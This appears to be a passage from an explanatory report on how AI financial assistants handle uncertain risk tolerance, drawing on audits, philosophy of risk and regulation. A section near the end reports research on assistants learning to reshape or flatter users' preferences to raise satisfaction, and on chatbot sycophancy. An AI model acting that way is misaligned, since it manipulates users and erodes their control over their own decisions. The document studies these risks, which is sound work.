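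Longer gaps therefore make her answers less biased but give her true attitude more time to change. Capponi and colleagues illustrate the model with a stock volatility of 20% and a client who has a 5% chance each month of a personal change, which might roughly double or halve her γ. With β at 4, their approximate formula gives the following errors.

| Time between questions | Average error, as a share of the right stock holding |
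|---|---|
| 1 month | 18% |
| 2 months | 14% |
| 4 months | 12% |
| 6 months | 13% |
| 12 months | 18% |

For a client who should hold 40% in stocks, the average error would be about 5 percentage points if the adviser asked every four months, and about 7 if it asked every month or once a year.

The best interval between questions is longer when the client reacts more strongly to the market or the market is more volatile. It is shorter when the client's circumstances change often or by a lot. If the market had no effect on a client's answers, the adviser should ask as often as possible.

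Capponi and colleagues did not test the model on real clients, and the four-month figure depends on the values they chose. They also assume that clients react to the average return since the last question, which is why waiting helps. Someone who reacts to this week's headlines will be just as biased after four months as after one. The adviser in the model relies on the latest answer until the next one arrives. An assistant that averaged several answers could ask more often without letting one bad week determine its advice.

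Some companies limit how quickly a client's answers can change her portfolio. Capponi and colleagues report that the robo-adviser Wealthfront allowed only one change of risk score a month and encouraged people who tried to make more than three changes in a year to find another investment manager. Such limits protect clients from reacting to every market move, but they could delay a change a client has good reason to make, for example after a divorce. The researchers' general framework allows a new question after such an event, so an assistant need not wait for the next scheduled one.

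### Warning the model about noisy answers

A developer can also add a warning to the model's instructions. Bakshi and colleagues tried this with the first 200 households in their audit. They told the models that the risk answer was not very reliable, and that about 4 in 10 people choose a different statement a couple of years later.

The warning reduced the average swing by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six of the models, and by 1.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Sonnet 5.5's swing fell from 11.2 points to 5.2, close to the 4.6 that Kelley's estimate would give. However, the models reduced their swings by moving nearly everyone toward a moderate portfolio, whereas Kelley's estimate moves each answer toward what is typical for similar people.

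The warning changed recommendations most for clients who were unwilling to take any financial risk. Without it, the models recommended an average of 4% in stocks for these clients. With it, they recommended 22%, which would put another $14,400 of an $80,000 account into stocks. For clients who chose the two boldest statements, the recommended share fell by 6 to 8 points. Because cautious answers are common, the average recommendation rose by 3 to 9 points for six of the models. Kelley's estimate would have moved the average by only about 2 points.

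The models also began to rely more on age. With the warning, the part of Mistral Large 4's advice that depended on age varied twice as much between clients, while the part that depended on their financial assets barely changed. Age is better evidence of how much risk a person can bear than of how much she wants to take, so the warning led the model to replace some of its evidence about tolerance with evidence about capacity.

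The side effects were sometimes worse when the profiles contained almost no useful information besides the risk rating, as in the Basel–Berlin study. For people in that study who had rated themselves 0 to 2 out of 10, the warning led Claude Haiku 5.5 to recommend 25 points more in stocks.

Developers who want to discount noisy answers could instead calculate the adjusted score in ordinary software and pass it to the model. Bakshi and colleagues prefer this because people can check the calculation and explain it to the client. But neither approach can identify which clients gave a mistaken answer. Whether an adviser should override a client who meant what she said is a separate question.

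### Asking about a changed answer

When a client's answer differs from her last one, an assistant can ask why. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with scripted clients based on the same 200 households. The models received each household's 2007 answer as the client's previous answer, along with a new answer for today.

The researchers wrote three versions of each client. In the first, she repeated her previous answer and confirmed it. In the second, she gave an answer one level bolder or more cautious, then explained that she had misunderstood the statements and that her previous answer still held. In the third, she gave the same changed answer but said she had deliberately changed her mind. A good adviser would keep the previous answer in the second version and use the new one in the third.

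The table shows how far the recommended stock share moved from the share for the client who had not changed, averaged across the seven models.

| What the model had | Change after a misunderstanding | Change after a deliberate change of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two answers | 33.5 points | 33.2 points |
| The two answers and the warning | 17.8 points | 17.5 points |
| A clarifying question and the client's reply | 1.9 points | 36.8 points |
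| The same question and reply, in a single prompt | 2.0 points | 36.2 points |

The first figure is much larger than the average swings in the main audit because all of these clients changed their answers. Without an explanation, the models could not tell a misunderstanding from a change of mind, so the warning reduced both responses by about half. The clarifying question almost eliminated the unwanted change. The remaining 1.9 points were no more than the models' advice typically varied when the researchers sent the same prompt twice. Putting the question and reply in a single prompt worked nearly as well, so the improvement came from the explanation rather than the back-and-forth.

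Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved its advice by 32.4 points after a confirmed change, compared with 22.9 when it had only the two answers. It may already have been discounting unexplained changes, which would also explain its smaller swings in the main audit. After the clarifying question, it recommended 2.8 points less in stocks to clients who confirmed that nothing had changed. The other models mostly avoided this small side effect.

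Real clients will often give less useful replies than the scripted ones did. The scripted question asked whether a new answer reflected a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or uncertainty. None of the scripted clients said she was uncertain, although that may be the most honest reply for many people. The woman who rated herself 6 in March and 4 in September might not know why her rating changed. Reminding her of the 6 could also lead her to repeat it to seem consistent, which would make her answers look more reliable without making them more accurate.

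Inexperienced investors may not understand what the assistant is asking. Takayanagi and colleagues note that a beginner might be unable to say whether she prefers bonds or exchange-traded funds (funds that people trade like stocks). The model in their study sometimes invented a preference when a client was unsure, and an assistant could make the same mistake when a user answers a clarifying question vaguely. The assistant must also notice the conflict and decide to ask about it, whereas Bakshi and colleagues supplied the question.

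A clear and sincere reply can still mislead, for example if a crash has made the user temporarily cautious. The method also can't detect when a user misunderstands the question the same way both times, and it can't help a new user with no earlier answer to compare.

An assistant could make the question easier by describing what the new answer would do. It could tell the woman that her drop from 6 to 4 would lower the recommended amount in stocks by roughly $10,000, show how much each portfolio might lose in a bad year, and ask which one she would rather hold. She could answer without knowing why her rating had changed. Bakshi and colleagues did not test a question like this, but it would be about the decision she has to make.

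## What should an assistant do when the user's risk tolerance remains uncertain?

If an assistant isn't sure how much risk a user will accept, it should explain what he could lose with each choice, check that he stands by his answer, and then follow it. When it can't ask, a reasonably cautious choice is easier to defend than a bold one. Replacing his answer with a statistical estimate without telling him might give better results on average, but it takes away his control over a decision about his own life.

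Suppose a 30-year-old man has $20,000 in savings that he won't need until he retires in 35 years. When the assistant asks how much risk he is willing to take, he chooses the option that says none. He has a steady job and no large debts, so he can afford some losses, but it's unclear whether he is willing to risk them.

### Four ways to respond to a refusal

The assistant could take the user at their word and recommend a savings account. It could adjust their answer toward what similar people usually say. It could give them the same cautious portfolio it gives everyone whose tolerance is uncertain. Or it could describe several portfolios and let them choose.

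The best response for him depends on why he refused. He may have answered carelessly and be about as risk-averse as the woman in the earlier example, with a γ of 4, or he may dread losses and have a γ of 20. The table shows how much better or worse off he would be each year than with a savings account. It uses the earlier formula, with an excess return of 5% and a volatility of 18%.

| Stock share | If his γ is 4 | If his γ is 20 |
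|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | +0.44% | +0.18% |
| 22% | +0.79% | −0.47% |
| 39% | +0.96% | −2.98% |

Following his answer costs the careless man almost 1% a year, which compounds to about 40% over 35 years. It costs the fearful man only about 0.2% a year compared with the best portfolio for him.

Models that were warned about noisy answers recommended 22% in stocks to clients like him. This correction would instead help the careless man and harm the fearful one. By these figures, it helps on average only if at least 37 in 100 people who refuse all risk are careless, and nobody knows the real share. Refusals aren't always firm, though. Among the poorest third of households in Bakshi and colleagues' audit, 62% of changes in answers were into or out of the most cautious level.

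Bakshi and colleagues point out that a single answer can't show whether such an adjustment corrects a slip or overrides a real preference. They also think that clients should be the ones to say how much risk they are willing to take.

A client's past choices could sometimes justify a correction. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment in which people described their preferences to an AI agent in writing and also chose between pairs of lotteries. The agent predicted their lottery choices better from their past choices than from their written descriptions. But lottery choices are a poor guide to decisions outside the laboratory, and a client who has never invested has no comparable record of investment choices.

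A cautious default of 10% looks better, because the table shows a gain for both men. But the formula assigns some stocks to anyone with a finite γ, so this gain doesn't show that he would accept them. The default would also cost a bold user with a γ of 2 about 1.5% a year. It makes more sense for people who haven't answered than for someone who has just said no.

Offering him options respects his refusal and also lets the assistant test it. The assistant could tell him that if the market fell by 35%, he would lose $700 with 10% in stocks and $1,540 with 22%. He may have imagined losing everything, in which case these figures would correct his perception of the risk. But the range of options can still influence his choice. An allocation of 20% in stocks looks moderate when the options run from 0% to 40%, while 50% looks moderate when they run from 0% to 100%. Some users also come to an assistant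 because they don't want to choose among portfolios themselves.

The best response combines these. The assistant should show him the options, say which it would suggest for most people with 35 years to save, and ask whether he still wants no stocks, since a clarifying question worked well in the scripted test. If he still does not want stocks, the assistant should help him find a good savings account.

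### Choosing for someone who hasn't said

Sometimes an assistant has to choose without knowing the user's risk tolerance, for example when it sets up an account that the user will review later. The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a principle for such cases. It is based on a theory in which two people who value outcomes identically and agree on the odds can still rationally make different choices.

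*Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak, 2017) illustrates the theory with a man who could leave a dull job for a start-up. The job has a utility of 4 for him. The start-up has a 20% chance of a utility of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so an ordinary calculation slightly favors it.

Buchak instead counts the gains in steps. He is sure of at least 1. He has an 80% chance of getting 3 more than that, a 30% chance of another 2, and a 1% chance of a final 1. A cautious man might give each step less weight than its probability, for instance by squaring it:

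Value of the start-up = 1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 = 3.10

He should therefore keep his job. A bold man might use the square root of each probability, which gives 4.88, and leave. In Buchak's view, both men are rational but differ in how much they care about the worse outcomes compared with the better ones.

Suppose an acquaintance hurts his shoulder, and the cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle a little. Someone might reasonably choose heat for himself, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for your acquaintance. The general principle is to use the other person's attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise to assume the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could have.

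Buchak contrasts this with buying ice cream for someone whose tastes you don't know. It's reasonable to buy chocolate if most people like it, but the fact that most people would risk the heat doesn't entitle you to take that risk for someone who might not. If she is right, that is also a reason not to adjust the saver's answer toward what people of his age and income usually say.

Buchak explains the difference by how well you could justify each choice afterward, since worse outcomes need stronger justification. If you use heat and it causes intense pain, "it might have been a spasm" is a weak excuse. But if you use ice and it fails to help a spasm, you can reasonably defend the choice by saying that heat might have hurt you badly. Good outcomes still count, so if a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely, you should use heat.

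The principle doesn't settle the saver's case. He has stated his attitude, which suggests deferring to him, but Buchak leaves open whether we should defer to an unreasonable attitude. The paper's examples include a woman who never drives because she fears an accident. Her choices are consistent, but she gives too much weight to the worst case. Keeping every dollar out of stocks for 35 years could be a similar mistake.

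It also isn't obvious which option is the cautious one. A savings account protects him from a crash, but not from inflation or from reaching 65 with too little to live on. If the worst outcome is poverty in old age, a portfolio with some stocks might be safer.

### Objections to a cautious default

Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, objects that Buchak doesn't explain why people may complain about too much risk taken on their behalf but not about too much caution. The point about excuses is an attempt to explain this difference, but it relies on much the same intuition. At 65, the saver could reasonably complain that the assistant was too cautious and let him miss decades of growth.

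In later work, Buchak compares the choice to sharing benefits fairly among a person's possible future selves, which favors protecting the worst-off one. Thoma replies that this reasoning should also apply when we know the person is bold, yet Buchak says to defer to the person in that case.

Other philosophers disagree about whether to take risks on behalf of vulnerable people. Thoma describes an argument by Hecht that a gamble can be permissible if it offers someone their only chance of a minimally decent life. If a savings account would leave the man too poor to retire, Hecht's argument would support choosing stocks. Jonker argues instead that vulnerability is an especially strong reason for caution when we don't know a person's attitude to risk.

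Bovens would allow more caution than Buchak does. He thinks it is reasonable to choose more cautiously for other people than they would for themselves, even when we know what they want, because we feel responsible for bad results. That defense suits a worried relative better than a software company, which might make its assistant cautious to avoid complaints and lawsuits, leaving the user with lower returns.

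Buchak also uses the principle in a larger argument about what makes a society fair, which asks what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. Nebel argues in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* that this leads to choices that every rational person affected would reject. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) rejects the assumption that people should reason as if they were equally likely to be anyone. Both objections are to the argument about society, so the advice about the shoulder could still hold.

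### One rule for millions of users

An assistant's default can affect millions of people, while a doctor who chooses the safer option affects one patient at a time. Thoma has also examined what happens when a designer makes many such choices at once.

In one of Thoma's examples, a computer must send a rescue team to one of two accidents. The team would certainly save one person at the first, and would have an even chance of saving three people or nobody at the second. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and that seems reasonable. But if the designer must set one rule for a hundred separate cases, the cautious rule saves 100 people, while the risky rule saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. From the designer's position, the cautious rule looks hard to justify.

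The right level of caution depends on whose decision the software is making. If it decides for each user, it should reflect that user's caution. If it carries out the policy of a company or regulator, it should mostly maximize the average result. Thoma thinks designers have to pick one perspective, because the two can require different programs.

The case for the average is weaker for investments than for rescues. The hundred rescues are independent, so good and bad luck balance out, but a market crash hits every investor at once. If an assistant moved a million cautious savers into stocks, they could all lose money in the same month.

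The results of knee operations are nearly independent from one patient to the next, so recommending surgery more often could almost guarantee a better total result across many patients. But a patient whose knee gets worse doesn't benefit from other patients' good results. When users bear the consequences of their own decisions, the assistant should advise each of them as an individual. The total is a better guide for setting the default for users who never answer questions about their risk tolerance, because the designer has to choose something for them anyway.

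Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* distinguishes AI agents that act as their user's proxy from those that are more like off-the-shelf tools. A proxy should share its user's attitude to risk. For a tool, it may be enough for the maker to state how much risk it takes, so that people can choose one that suits them. A personalized assistant seems closer to a proxy, since its makers advertise that it adapts to the user.

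### A preference to respect or a mistake to correct?

Suppose a patient must choose between a treatment that will certainly shorten her life by two years and one with a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years. The second shortens it by 1.8 years on average. She prefers the first, but her doctor picks the second, and she happens to lose no years. Thoma uses a case like this to ask whether the doctor has wronged the patient.

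If an attitude to risk is only a way of pursuing other goals, such as a long life, the patient got everything she wanted, and Thoma finds the case for deferring to her doubtful. If she also cares about not facing a chance of something terrible, the doctor denied her something she valued, even if it turned out well, and Thoma finds the case for deferring strong.

The saver may dislike risk only because he wants a secure retirement. If so, showing him that cash could leave him poor may change his mind. Or he may hate the thought of his savings falling, even if they later recover. That worry could last for 35 years, and choosing a portfolio without accounting for it would make his life worse.

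Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, argues that doctors should defer to the attitude a patient endorses on reflection, which may differ from the one she usually shows. Some people who always play safe wish they didn't, and some habitual gamblers wish they were more careful. An assistant can find out which attitude a cautious saver endorses by asking whether he is glad to be so cautious or would like help taking a little more risk.

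But reflection doesn't seem to make people bolder in general. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make imaginary choices about investing for retirement. Some choices presented the same gamble in two ways. When a student answered the two versions differently, the researchers showed the student both answers and asked whether the difference made sense. They also showed students pairs of answers that already agreed, to check whether they would change them just because someone had asked.

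The 237 students who took part twice revised 46.0% of their inconsistent choices but only 1.9% of their consistent ones. By the end, they made 8.4% of the possible inconsistencies, down from 22.4%, and the estimated random error in their choices had fallen by 70%. Some students may have guessed that the researchers wanted consistent answers, but the low revision rate for consistent choices suggests that this pressure was limited.

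Average risk aversion didn't change systematically, although Benjamin and colleagues could estimate it only roughly. People had made mistakes, but not mainly by being too cautious, which counts against treating caution in general as an error. But the saver chose the lowest level on the scale, so any mistake in his answer must have made him look too cautious. That is a reason to check his answer, but not to change it without asking.

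This assumes that the user had a preference before anyone asked. Some psychologists think people form preferences while answering. If so, there may be no true value for Kelley's estimate to approach, and averaging the user's answers would combine several different decisions instead of canceling out errors. The Cornell students may also have been making up their minds instead of correcting mistakes.

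When a user's risk tolerance remains uncertain, the assistant can't defend its advice by claiming to know what the user really wants. It can only make sure the user decides under good conditions. It should describe both the possible losses and gains, give the user time, and avoid suggesting a number before they have thought about it. The user may still refuse all risk, but the decision will be better informed and more clearly their own.

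### When advice changes the attitude

An assistant that helps people form their preferences can also shape them to suit itself. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) shows how ordinary training can reward this. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He would hate the first exposure and rate it −100, but it would turn him into a believer who rates each later exposure +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is positive by the third exposure, although the original Bob would have objected to all of it.

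A financial assistant trained on users' satisfaction could face the same incentive. It might learn that praising the saver's caution pleases him more than discussing his retirement, or that excitement about stocks keeps him coming back. Either way, his later answers would seem to confirm that the assistant had understood him.

Always serving the preferences he had at 30 isn't safe either, because the assistant would have no reason to help him learn or change his mind, and might discourage it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences an AI system should serve as a person changes. Each one either encourages some unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system often shouldn't act at all.

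AI advice can change how much risk people take. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, had 400 South Korean employees divide an imaginary pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each then saw either a bold portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo or a cautious one from GPT-4o, both produced from the same information, and could revise their own. About 37% of the difference between the two recommended portfolios carried over to people's final portfolios. Four in five people revised their portfolios, typically moving about halfway toward the advice. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference.

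An assistant could easily mistake this effect for the user's own attitude. Suppose two groups of people would all have chosen to hold 40% in stocks, but one model recommends 60% to the first group and another recommends 20% to the second. At a rate of 37%, the groups might end up with about 47% and 33%. Using Merton's rule and only their account data, software would estimate a γ of 3.3 for the first group and 4.7 for the second.

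People may also follow bad advice. In an experiment reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two index funds, one of which was better in every respect. The share who chose the better fund rose by more than 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it and fell by almost 30 points when the chatbot promoted the worse one. No level of risk tolerance could justify choosing the worse fund, so a user's decision to follow advice is weak evidence that the advice suits them.

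Flattery doesn't necessarily make people more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30 tasks, including dividing a portfolio, and recorded which way each person was leaning. The chatbot they talked to was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's leaning than one that opposed it. The conversations still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. If the same happens with attitudes to risk, cautious and bold users would be harder to tell apart after using an assistant.

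The effect also varies by decision. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people considered AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, yet gave no more or less to charity after talking to either. These experiments measured decisions made soon after the advice, so they don't show whether the advice changes a person's attitude for years.

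An assistant can limit its influence on a user's answers by asking about risk before it recommends anything. It should also record which advice came before each answer, and not count a portfolio it suggested as new evidence about the user. It doesn't have to avoid all influence. If a user learns how stocks have recovered from past crashes and becomes more willing to own them, the user has changed their mind for a good reason.

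### What the rules require

Financial regulators already expect human and automated advisers to ask about risk. Under the EU's main investment law, MiFID II, a firm that gives personal investment advice must find out the client's knowledge and experience, ability to bear losses, and risk tolerance. If it can't get this information, it must not make a recommendation. The European Securities and Markets Authority advises firms not to rely too heavily on clients' self-assessments and to look for contradictions, such as a cautious profile combined with ambitious goals. A firm advising the saver would therefore have to discuss the conflict with him.

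In the United States, Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend securities, which includes considering the customer's risk tolerance. An older suitability rule from FINRA, the brokers' own regulator, covers recommendations that the regulation doesn't. Registered investment advisers have a separate fiduciary duty to their clients. Bakshi and colleagues propose that a suitability assessment should also report how much the advice would change if the client answered again, though they don't claim the law already requires this.

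These rules apply to particular firms and activities, so they don't automatically cover a general-purpose assistant. Advice that triggers the US rules typically recommends that a person buy, sell or hold specific securities, based on their finances, risk tolerance and goals, according to *Between the Lines* (Li, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Explaining how stock funds work would normally fall outside that description, while telling the saver to put $4,000 into a named fund would come much closer. A conversation can move gradually from one to the other without any single reply looking like advice. Because the judgment depends heavily on context, as Li and colleagues note, a company's statement that its assistant is not a registered adviser may not settle whether the rules apply.

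Data-protection law applies more broadly because it covers the use of personal data whether or not the assistant gives financial advice. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, using someone's data to predict their preferences or behavior counts as profiling. Users have a right to see the personal data a company holds about them and to have mistakes corrected, which should include a stored guess that they are risk-averse. The regulation also gives health data extra protection.

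The regulation also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. A recommendation the saver can ignore would usually not count, but an assistant's decision to move his money without asking him might.

In its constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh a user's welfare against their autonomy when a legal activity endangers only that user, and generally to favor autonomy. By that standard, Claude should accept the saver's confirmed refusal and a bold user's decision to walk a dangerous ridge alone, as long as both know the risks. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to give useful information on financial and medical matters without giving regulated advice, and to suggest a professional where appropriate.

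The companies' rules on personal data mostly limit which sources an assistant may use. They wouldn't stop an assistant from using ordinary conversations to form an impression of the saver's willingness to take risks. He could correct that impression only if the assistant told him about it.
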